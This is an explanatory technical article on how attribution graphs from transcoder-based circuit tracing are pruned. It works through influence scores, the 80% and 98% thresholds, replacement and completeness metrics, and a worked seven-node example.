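# Pruning attribution graphs to a readable subgraph

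## What an attribution graph contains and why it is cut down

An attribution graph maps the computation a language model used to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, the concepts active inside the model, and the likely next words. Its edges are weighted by how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave the method its present form in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, which is too many for anyone to read, so researchers prune the graph, deleting most of it before they study it.

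### Features and transcoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts that add to this list. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

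A single neuron in an MLP usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units for explaining what the MLP computes. The common explanation for this mixing is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the MLP's computation in features. A feature is a learned unit that is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to a concept a person can name. To name a feature, researchers look at the text passages that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely.

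The second network is a transcoder. It takes the input of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output by way of features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it in two steps, where x is the MLP's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z holds the activations of all features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most activations at zero. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their transcoders 32 times as many features as the residual stream has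 dimensions.

A feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT) contributes only to the output of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Both kinds compute their activations in the same way but differ in their decoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, defines a separate decoder matrix for each pair of source and target layers in a CLT, and writes the reconstruction of an MLP's output as the sum of the contributions from its own layer and all earlier ones.

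The extra matrices make a CLT require more compute, but its graphs are shorter. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer, which keeps it strong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that PLTs produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT had such features only in the first layer. They acknowledge that if the model does pass the information along in steps, the CLT graph hides those steps.

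Researchers dispute how natural these units are. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features closely match a single MLP neuron in both encoder and decoder. These features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, with the highest share in the largest model. The remaining features varied more between training runs. A second transcoder trained on the same language model would therefore produce partly different nodes, so a graph describes the model in terms of one particular transcoder's features.

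### The replacement model and its local version

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well it matches the original on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and with it the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the prompts. Small errors in one layer change the next layer's input, and they accumulate.

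A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record the gap between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token position. They then add each gap back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the denominators by which the model rescales the residual stream, at their values from the original run.

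The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and outputs exactly, but it does so by construction, so the match does not show that the two models work by the same mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

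Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information attention carries from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. No edge represents how the model located that token, presumably by matching the word "Aunt" before it, so no pruning rule can recover this step.

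### Nodes and edges

The graph of the local replacement model has four types of node:

- input nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at a given token position, so that a feature active on two tokens appears twice;
- error nodes, which hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce, at a given layer and position;
- output nodes, which are the logits of the likely next tokens.

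*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source implementation that by default includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten tokens.

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t. When the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two. In the simplest case, with per-layer transcoders and both features on the same token, Dunefsky and colleagues obtain the linear weight by taking the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. It measures how far the direction that the source writes coincides with the direction that the target reads, and it is the same on every prompt. In the general case, w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from source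 to target, including those that pass through attention blocks with their patterns frozen.

The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation, which is its value before the activation function determines whether it is active. This is because the pre-activation is a dot product between the feature's encoder vector and the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers) and whatever the earlier layers have added. The dot product therefore splits into a sum of dot products, one for each contributor. In an ordinary model, this split could not continue back through the MLPs, because an MLP's output depends nonlinearly on its inputs. In the local replacement model, features and constant errors replace the MLPs, and attention and rescaling act as fixed linear operations, so the split can continue back to the input tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues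 omit one small term, the constant bias that their transcoders add to each pre-activation.

Suppose a target feature has three incoming edges. The first comes from a source with activation 4 and linear weight 0.5, so its value is 2. The second comes from a source with activation 3 and linear weight −0.2, so its value is −0.6. The third comes from an error node and has a value of 0.1. The target's pre-activation is the sum of these edges, 1.5. Edges record only direct effects, so if one feature affects another through a third, that influence appears as a path of two edges.

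Error nodes have outgoing edges and no incoming ones. The gap that an error node represents affects later features, but the transcoder doesn't show what produced it, so any causal chain traced back to an error node stops there. Sometimes this leaves the model's behavior largely unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the prompt.

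### The acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The institution is fictional, so the 18-layer model cannot have memorised its acronym, but it correctly completes it with "DAG". The graph traces back from the output node, which is the single token "DAG".

Three main paths lead to the output, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with D in the first remaining position. Features for the other two words do the same for A and G in their positions. The features that promote each letter have positive edges to a "say DAG" feature and to the output itself. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, carried by attention without intervening MLP features. Features that respond to being inside an acronym,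 or inside one that already begins with N, also have positive edges to the output.

The word "National" has very little influence in this graph. The researchers suspect it matters mainly by shaping attention patterns, which the graph does not cover.

This account fits in a small diagram because Ameisen and colleagues simplified it a great deal. For instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but the researchers drew them as one box because it only matters here that the word starts with D. They made the diagram from a pruned graph, which was itself cut down from a much larger one.

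### How large the full graph is

In the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, on the order of a hundred features are active at each token position. The average was 88 out of 10 million features in the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, and 235 out of 30 million in the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of nodes grows with the length of the prompt, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Twenty tokens with 235 active features each give 4,700 feature nodes, or about 22 million ordered pairs. An edge between features can only run from an earlier layer to a later one and can't run backwards in the text, which rules out about three quarters of the pairs and leaves more than five million possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts.

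Computing so many edges is feasible because a single backward pass through the model gives all the incoming edges of one node. Storing them is harder because large graphs fit poorly in memory, so Hanna and Ameisen compute incoming edges for at most 7,500 features, the ones they estimate to be most influential. On a long prompt, they therefore select features before the graph is complete and ready to prune.

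The tightest limit on a graph's size is how much a person can read, because they have to inspect each feature's examples to work out what it represents. Hanna and colleagues call the unpruned graph "dense and difficult to understand". With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

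### Pruning a description

Pruning an attribution graph means taking a finished table of edge weights, calculating which entries matter most, and dropping the rest. It leaves the language model unchanged and does not run it again. This differs from the older meaning of "pruning" in machine learning, which is removing some of a neural network's weights to save storage or make it run faster, producing a different, smaller network.

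Dropping a feature from the graph therefore does not show what the model would have done without it. To find that out, a researcher has to ablate the feature by setting its activation to zero in the running model and measuring what changes. Also, once pruning removes some of a feature's incoming edges, the rest no longer add up to its pre-activation, and a reader who sees only the pruned graph cannot tell how much is missing.

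Earlier methods tied pruning more closely to the model's behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) proposed an algorithm called ACDC, which prunes a graph of a model's own components, such as attention heads and MLPs. Starting from the output, it takes one edge at a time, replaces its signal with the signal from a prompt where the behaviour under study is absent, and reruns the model. If the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones, rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of 32,000 edges. ACDC bases each decision on an actual intervention, but running the model once per edge takes a lot of compute when a graph has millions of edges.

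Dunefsky and colleagues worked with transcoder features and avoided the reruns. They start from one feature, calculate how much every earlier feature and attention head contributes to it, keep only the top few contributors, and repeat the step from each of those. They then merge the paths into a graph. Because the search is greedy, it doesn't trace back any further on a path from a contributor it drops, even if many such weak routes would together have contributed a lot. Ameisen and colleagues use what they call a "more global pruning algorithm", which ranks each node by its influence on the output over all paths through the graph before removing anything.

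## The two-step pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues

The algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025 prunes nodes first and then edges. It scores every node by its influence on the output, summed over all paths, and keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then recomputes the node scores on the smaller graph, scores each remaining edge, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total edge score.

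Readers can follow each step by hand on an invented graph with seven nodes: one output node L, three features F1, F2 and F3, two input tokens E1 and E2, and one error node R.

| Target | Incoming edges |
|---|---|
| L | F1 +6, F2 +2, F3 −1, R +1 |
| F1 | E1 +3, R +1 |
| F2 | E2 only |
| F3 | E2 only |

The weights of the two edges from E2 make no difference to the result, because each is the only edge into its target.

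### Turning edge weights into shares

The algorithm first takes the absolute value of every edge weight. An edge with weight −1 then counts as much as one with weight +1, so a feature that suppresses the output can rank as high as one that promotes it. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, which would ignore suppressing edges.

It then divides each absolute weight by the total for all edges into the same target:

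A[t, s] = |weight of the edge from s to t| / sum of |weights| of all edges into t

The result is a matrix A in which each row represents a target, each column represents a source, and the entries in a row sum to 1. The absolute weights of the four edges into L add up to 10, so L's row has 0.6 for F1, 0.2 for F2, 0.1 for F3 and 0.1 for R. F1's row has 0.75 for E1 and 0.25 for R. The rows for F2 and F3 each have a single 1, for E2. Tokens and error nodes have no incoming edges, so their rows contain only zeros.

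These two operations discard some information. The signed inputs to L add up to 8, and F1 supplies 6 of that, or 75%, but its share in A is 60%. The difference is larger when big inputs cancel. A target with inputs of +10 and −9 has a pre-activation of only 1, yet the two sources have shares of 53% and 47% in A, the same as if both inputs had the same sign. Normalising also removes the overall size of a target's input. A feature whose inputs total 0.1 divides its credit among its sources in the same way as one whose inputs total 100, and only its outgoing edges determine how much credit it has to divide.

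### Adding up the paths

A contains only direct effects. To get the strength of a longer path, the algorithm multiplies the shares along it. L takes 0.6 of its input from F1, and F1 takes 0.75 of its input from E1, so the path from E1 to L has a strength of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. E2 reaches L by two paths, one through F2 with a strength of 0.2 and one through F3 with a strength of 0.1, for a total of 0.3.

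Multiplying A by itself does this for all pairs of nodes at once. Each entry of A² is a sum over every possible intermediate node, and each term in the sum is the product of the two shares along that route. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models, describes A² in the same way, as the table of all two-step attributions. A³ covers paths of three edges, and so on. Adding all the powers gives the indirect influence matrix, which despite its name includes the direct edges too:

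B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The infinite sum is called a Neumann series, and the formula on the right computes it with a single matrix inversion.

*SCAN* gives the formula on the condition that the norm of A, a measure of its size, is below 1. A fails this condition if the norm is the largest row sum, because its rows sum to exactly 1. The formula still holds because an attribution graph has no cycles. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so every power of A higher than the length of the longest path is zero. In the example, A³ is zero, so (I − A)(I + A + A²) = I − A³ = I, which confirms that (I − A)⁻¹ equals I + A + A².

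The sum over all paths includes the many weak paths that the greedy search of Dunefsky and colleagues can miss. Suppose a token reaches the output through 100 features, and each path has a strength of 0.005. A greedy search might drop every path, but in B they add up to 0.5, so the token ranks high. The features still rank low, since each has an influence of only 0.005.

### Node influence

The row of B that belongs to an output node holds the summed path strength from every other node to that output. If the graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighting each by the probability p(t) that the model assigns to token t:

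influence(s) = sum over output nodes t of p(t) × B[t, s]

For example, if a node has a path strength of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.6 and a path strength of 0.1 to a token with probability 0.3, its influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33.

The edges into an output node measure contributions to a token's logit relative to the average logit over all tokens. A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final residual stream. Before computing the edges, Hanna and Ameisen subtract the mean of all tokens' unembedding vectors from the token's own vector. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the model's prediction, and the subtraction makes the weight of its edge to the output node zero.

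The small graph has a single output, which gets a weight of 1. Its nodes rank as follows:

| Node | Path strength to L | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 32% |
| E1 | 0.6 × 0.75 | 0.45 | 55% |
| E2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.30 | 71% |
| R | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.25 | 84% |
| F2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 95% |
| F3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.9.

The published pseudocode, taken literally, does not produce these numbers. It multiplies B by the vector of output probabilities, with the vector on the right. Since the rows of B are targets, this product sums the paths from the outputs to each node. No edge leaves an output node, so every node gets a score of zero, and the next line divides zero by zero. The paper's text describes a weighted average of the output rows, which is the product with the vector on the left of B, or equivalently the transpose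 of B times the vector. This product gives the values in the table.

The slip probably comes from mixing two matrix conventions. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to diffusion models, presents the same calculation with sources as rows and targets as columns. In that layout, a node's influence on the target is an entry in the target's column, so multiplying B on the right by a vector selects it correctly.

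### Influence as a random walk

Because the shares in each row sum to 1, they can serve as probabilities for a random walk that starts at the output and goes backwards through the graph. At each node, the walk moves to one of the sources with probability equal to that source's share. It ends when it reaches a token or an error node, because these have no incoming edges. If there are several outputs, the walk starts at one of them, chosen according to the model's probabilities. When the included outputs cover only 95% of the probability, each node's influence is 5% smaller than the probability that the walk reaches it, but the ranking and the shares don't change.

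The entry A[t, s] is then the chance of moving from t to s in one step, and the same entry of A² is the chance of getting there in exactly two. Because the graph has no cycles, a walk can visit s only once, so summing these chances over all numbers of steps gives the probability that the walk passes through s. This probability is the node's influence. E1 has an influence of 0.45 because 45% of walks from L pass through it.

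Adding up the influence of all nodes therefore gives the average number of nodes that a walk visits after leaving the output, which is the same as its average number of steps. The small graph allows five walks:

| Walk | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| L, F1, E1 | 45% | 2 |
| L, F1, R | 15% | 2 |
| L, F2, E2 | 20% | 2 |
| L, F3, E2 | 10% | 2 |
| L, R | 10% | 1 |

The average length is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 steps, which matches the sum of the influences.

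### Which nodes survive at 80%

Researchers describe the node cutoff in two slightly different ways. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues keeps a node if the cumulative share up to and including it is at most 80%. In the small graph, this keeps F1, E1 and E2, which together hold 71% of the total, and drops R, which would bring the share to 84%. Hanna and Ameisen describe the same step as taking the minimum number of top nodes that sum to 80%, which would keep R. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also uses the smallest set that reaches the threshold, but its default threshold is 95%.

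In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two versions differ by a single node and the choice rarely matters. In the small graph, the choice determines whether the reader sees any error node, even though a quarter of all walks end at one. The "at most" version also keeps nothing when one node holds more than 80% of the total. And it would delete the output nodes, which have an influence of zero because no edges leave them. An implementation has to exempt them, since the edge pass starts from the outputs.

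Both versions keep E2 but drop F2 and F3, the only nodes that connect it to the output. E2 ranks third because it collects the influence of both features, each too weak to be kept on its own. The pruned graph therefore contains a highly ranked token with no path to L. *SCAN* deletes nodes that no longer contribute to any other node after it prunes edges. In this example, that step would remove the disconnected E2, but the graph would then omit a token that 30% of walks lead to.

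### What the 80% measures

Ameisen and colleagues write that their defaults typically shrink the graph "while only reducing the behavior explained by 20%". They are more careful in their appendix, where they write that the thresholds determine the percentage of "total logit influence" lost only "very roughly speaking". In terms of the random walk, the percentage is a share of the total steps. That total is 1.9 in the small graph, and the threshold sets how much of it the retained nodes must account for.

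A node's influence is different from its share of the output's probability. If the edge from F2 to L has the effect its weight indicates, removing it lowers L's logit from 8 to 6. If the only competing token also has a logit of 8, the probability of L falls from 50% to 12%. If the competitor has a logit of 0, the probability stays above 99%. F2's influence is 0.20 in both cases, because the calculation compares the inputs to L with one another and ignores the competing token's logit.

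It also differs from the share of walks that remain intact. F1, E1 and E2, the nodes the rule kept, hold 71% of the summed influence, but only one of the five walks stays entirely within them, and it has a probability of 45%.

Every node on a route adds its influence to the total, so a long route accounts for more of the total than a short one of the same strength. Suppose that an output receives 55% of its input through a chain of seven features that starts at one token, and the other 45% through a single feature that starts at another token. Each of the eight nodes on the long route has an influence of 0.55, and each of the two on the short route has 0.45. The total is 5.3, and the long route holds 4.4 of it, or 83%. The smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% is therefore the long route alone. Pruning to that set removes the feature that carries 45% of the output's input, and a reader couldn't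 tell this from the percentage.

Real graphs can contain such chains, particularly with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The seven Copenhagen features on the Zagreb prompt are an example. Such repetitions take up less of the total in the graph of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

The length of the paths also affects how much of the total influence belongs to features. Every walk ends at exactly one token or error node, so the influences of these nodes always add up to 1. In the small graph, E1, E2 and R have influences of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the features' influences add up to 0.9. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for their CLT and 3.7 for their PLTs, counting paths from the tokens to the output. If walks had these average lengths, tokens and error nodes would account for about 43% of the total in the CLT graph and about 27% in the PLT graph. An 80% threshold therefore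 cuts the two graphs differently, and the pruned graphs may not be equally complete.

### Pruning the edges

The edge pass starts from the graph of surviving nodes. It computes the shares again, using only the edges that are left, and then the node influences. Each edge gets a score:

edge score(s→t) = A[t, s] × influence(t)

An output node has zero influence, which would give every edge into it a score of zero, so the algorithm uses the token's probability in place of its influence. An edge's score is the probability that the random walk crosses it. The score is high only if the edge supplies a large share of the input to a target that matters, so an edge that supplies all the input of a feature with little influence scores low. A node's influence is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, so the scores of all edges again add up to the average length of a walk.

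The algorithm ranks the edges by score and keeps the top ones up to 98% of the total. Unlike in the node pass, the pseudocode keeps the edge that crosses the threshold. But if the pseudocode is followed literally, the misplaced product in this pass gives every target other than an output a score of zero, so only edges that run directly into an output survive and all the intermediate steps disappear.

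With the "at most 80%" version of the node cutoff, the small graph has nodes L, F1, E1 and E2 at the start of the edge pass. The only remaining edges are F1 to L and E1 to F1. Each is now the only edge into its target, so each has a share of 1 and a score of 1. Both are needed to reach 98%, so the final graph is a chain from E1 through F1 to L, with E2 unconnected.

If R survives the node pass, four edges remain:

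| Edge | Calculation | Score | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to L | 6/7 × 1 | 0.86 | 46% |
| E1 to F1 | 3/4 × 0.86 | 0.64 | 81% |
| R to F1 | 1/4 × 0.86 | 0.21 | 92% |
| R to L | 1/7 × 1 | 0.14 | 100% |

The first three fall short of 98%, so the algorithm keeps all four.

Recomputing the shares raises F1's share of the absolute input to L from 60% in the full graph to 100% in the single chain, because the calculation no longer includes F2, F3 and R. Likewise, the 98% is a share of only what the node pass left. A reader who saw only the final chain would conclude that E1 fully accounts for L, although only 45% of walks in the full graph follow that route. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they avoid this by counting the removed nodes as error.

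### How much the defaults remove

Most of the typical five-hundredfold reduction in edges comes from the node pass. Removing 90% of the nodes also removes about 99% of the edges, because an edge is kept only if both of its nodes are. The edge pass then removes about 80% of the remaining edges. Ameisen and colleagues note that the exact figures depend on prompt length.

For the 20-token prompt estimated earlier, the default thresholds would leave about 470 of the 4,700 feature nodes and about 10,000 of the five million possible edges. A 98% threshold can remove most of the remaining edges because a typical node has many very weak inputs that together account for only about 2% of the score.

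Ameisen and colleagues set the two thresholds by hand, to preserve important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret, and they call the choice "arbitrary". In their ablation tests, a feature's influence predicted the effect of switching it off better than its direct edge to the output did. This supports the order in which the algorithm ranks nodes but doesn't show where to set the cutoff.

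### The adaptive variant for long prompts

The algorithm as described needs the full graph before it can prune. Building it takes one backward pass for every active feature, and on a long prompt most of these passes would be for nodes that the algorithm then deletes.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use an adaptive version, which builds only the most influential part of the graph. They call a node explored once they have computed its incoming edges. The procedure is:

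1. Compute the incoming edges of the output nodes.
2. Calculate the influence of every node found so far, treating unexplored nodes as error nodes, so that nothing leads into them.
3. Select the k most influential unexplored nodes and compute their incoming edges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of explored nodes reaches a set target.

The random walk now also stops whenever it reaches an unexplored feature. The backward pass for a node finds all its sources at once, including unexplored ones, so the shares in its row of A are exact. But the calculation misses walks that would have continued through unexplored features. An estimated influence can therefore be too low but never too high, and it can only rise as the procedure explores more nodes.

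In the small graph with k = 1, the first step finds F1 with an influence of 0.6, F2 with 0.2, and F3 and R with 0.1 each. The procedure then explores F1, which adds E1 with an influence of 0.45 and raises R from 0.10 to 0.25. If it stops there, F2 and F3 count as error nodes, and 30% of walks end at them. E2, which came third in the full ranking, ahead of R, does not appear in the graph because the only edges that lead to it belong to F2 and F3.

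The greedy search is slow to find nodes like E2, which collect their influence from many weak features, because it explores those features last. Exploring F2 would reveal E2 with an influence of 0.20, and exploring F3 would raise that to its true value of 0.30. A larger budget reduces this problem but requires more backward passes.

Hanna and Ameisen explore at most 7,500 features and recalculate the influences only intermittently. They report that attribution takes from a few seconds on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model to a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one. To display the graph, they then apply the 80% and 98% thresholds.

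When the search stops early, the 80% refers to a smaller total. After the procedure explores only L and F1, the influences in the small graph add up to 1.6 instead of 1.9, because walks that reach F2 or F3 end one step sooner. The "at most 80%" rule then keeps only F1 and E1, which hold 66% of the new total but would hold 55% of the total in the full graph.

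## One prompt at four thresholds: what is discarded and how it is counted

The 80% and 98% thresholds set how much of the summed influence a pruned graph retains. Some of that influence can belong to error nodes, so the thresholds do not measure how much of the model's computation the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores between 0 and 1, replacement and completeness. Both compare error nodes with features and tokens, but they treat partly explained paths differently.

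### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of path strength reaching the output that starts at input tokens and not at error nodes:

replacement = influence of all tokens / (influence of all tokens + influence of all error nodes)

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk moving backwards from the output ends at a token. In the seven-node graph, the tokens E1 and E2 have influences of 0.45 and 0.30, and the error node R has 0.25, so the replacement score is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75.

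The completeness score is a weighted average over all nodes with incoming edges. For each of these targets, researchers calculate the share of its input that comes from features and tokens, and weight it by the target's influence on the output:

completeness = sum over targets t of influence(t) × (1 − error share of t's input) / sum over targets t of influence(t)

An output node again counts with its probability. The seven-node graph has four targets:

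| Target | Weight | Share of input not from R | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| F2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| F3 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 1.65 and the weights to 1.9, so the completeness score is 1.65/1.9, or 0.87. This is the share of the walk's steps that land on a feature or a token.

Ameisen and colleagues write that the completeness score gives more "partial credit" than the replacement score. Suppose an output gets all its input through a chain of three features, and the earliest feature gets all its input from an error node. Every walk back from the output then takes four steps. The completeness score is 0.75 because three of those steps land on features, but the replacement score is 0 because no walk reaches a token. The graph shows three steps of the computation but not what in the prompt started them.

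A walk stops at the first error node it reaches, so it can take at most one step onto an error node. This gives an exact relation between the scores:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / average number of steps

For the seven-node graph, completeness is 1 − 0.25/1.9 = 0.87. Since every walk takes at least one step, completeness is never lower than replacement. It can also be high when replacement is low, if the walks are long.

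### Counting deleted nodes as error

Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph with the same two measures, "but with pruned nodes now counting towards the error terms". A simple way to do this is to keep the shares from the full graph and end the walk whenever it reaches a deleted node. The adaptive version of the algorithm treats unexplored nodes the same way.

Under the "at most 80%" rule, the seven-node graph keeps the output, F1, E1 and E2. The walk can now reach a token only through L, F1 and E1, a path with a probability of 45%, so the replacement score falls to 0.45. E2 is still in the graph but adds nothing to the score, because the walk stops at F2 or F3 before reaching it. The average walk is 1.6 steps long, and the completeness score is 1 − 0.55/1.6 = 0.66.

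The result is very different if a researcher recomputes the shares on the pruned graph and scores it as though nothing else had existed:

| What the researcher scores | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Pruned graph, deleted nodes counted as error | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Pruned graph alone, R deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned graph alone, R kept | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Deleting R leaves a chain with no error node, so both scores are perfect, even though a quarter of all walks in the full graph end at an error node. If R is kept but F2 and F3 are deleted, the pruned graph scores lower than the full graph, because all the input to F2 and F3 came from a token. Pruning can therefore raise or lower a score computed this way, depending on which nodes fall below the cutoff.

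Counting deleted nodes as error prevents pruning from raising either score above its value for the full graph. Any walk that still reaches a token after pruning also reached it before, so the replacement score can't rise. Pruning also can't lengthen the walks, so by the relation above, completeness can't rise either.

The drawback is that one number now combines two kinds of loss. After pruning, 55% of walks in the seven-node graph fail to reach a token. R accounts for 25 percentage points of this, and the removal of F2 and F3 accounts for the other 30. A better transcoder would reduce the loss from R, while a higher threshold would recover the walks lost by removing F2 and F3.

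*DifFRACT* counts these losses separately. Its procedure computes incoming edges for a limited number of features and assigns the contributions of the others to separate "truncation-error" nodes. Pruning then ranks only features and inputs and keeps every error node, so it cannot remove the evidence of a poor reconstruction. The default pruning increases the average relative gap between a target's pre-activation and the sum of its inputs by about 4 percentage points. That figure isn't comparable to a loss of completeness, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the sum.

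Other tools use the same names for different quantities. The versions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, count only features that belong to a labelled group, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes. A feature that survives pruning but belongs to no group adds nothing to the score, so 0.70 on Neuronpedia does not mean the same thing as 0.70 from Ameisen and colleagues.

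Some researchers measure error only on the nodes that survive pruning. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, prunes at 80% and then sums the influence scores of the remaining error nodes as a proxy for how much of the computation is unexplained. In the seven-node graph, this sum would be zero if R fell just below the cutoff. A single node matters less in larger graphs, but the sum still omits every error node that pruning removed.

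### The sweep on one acronym

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The graph is for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their 18-layer model completes with "SG". The first three columns below contain their figures, and the last three follow from them by subtraction and division.

| Threshold | Completeness | Nodes | Nodes removed since the row above | Completeness lost | Loss per node removed |
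|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 | | | |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 | 99 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 | 82 | 0.13 | 0.0016 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 | 28 | 0.12 | 0.0043 |

Each node removed in the last step lowers completeness about eleven times as much as one removed in the first. The loss per node grows because the algorithm deletes the least influential nodes first. The 27 nodes that remain at 0.70 give a completeness of 0.58 on their own, while the next 28 add 0.12 and the 82 after those add 0.13.

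Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 removes 60% of the nodes and reduces completeness by 13 points. Lowering it further to 0.70 removes about half of the remaining nodes and reduces completeness by another 12 points. These figures don't establish 0.80 as the right setting. The choice depends on how many nodes a researcher is willing to inspect and whether the mechanism they want to find involves strong or weak nodes. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes 181 nodes, which could include an entire mechanism made up of weak features.

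The largest deletion happens between the unpruned graph and the first row. The prompt has about eight tokens. If the graph comes from the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which averages 88 active features per token, it starts with about 700 feature nodes. The model has MLPs in 17 of its 18 layers, and each can have one error node per token, which adds at most 136 nodes. By this estimate, the 0.95 setting removes about 600 of about 840 nodes, and the default keeps between 6% and 7% of the original nodes.

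Completeness is lower than the threshold in every row, by 8, 7, 10 and 12 points. In a full graph, completeness equals the share of total influence held by features and tokens. The gap grows overall as the threshold falls, probably because deleting a node also ends every walk that would have continued through it. If deletion removed only the node's own share, the gap would equal the share held by surviving error nodes and could only shrink. Similarly, in the seven-node graph, F1, E1 and E2 hold 71% of the total influence, but the completeness score after pruning is 0.66.

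The sweep does not include replacement scores, which are likely to be much lower than the completeness scores. A completeness of 0.70 corresponds to a replacement score of 0.40 if walks in the default graph average two steps before they end, or 0.55 if they average 1.5. Either way, about half of the influence on the output would no longer trace back to the prompt.

### From one prompt to many

The acronym prompt comes from a set that Ameisen and colleagues chose to exercise basic skills and used while developing their method, so ordinary text may give different results. For their quantitative tests of graphs, they used short passages of pretraining text, each with a target token that is not trivial to predict. One passage, from a description of an invention, ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically" and continues with "coupled". They used only 260 passages because generating graphs takes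 a lot of computation.

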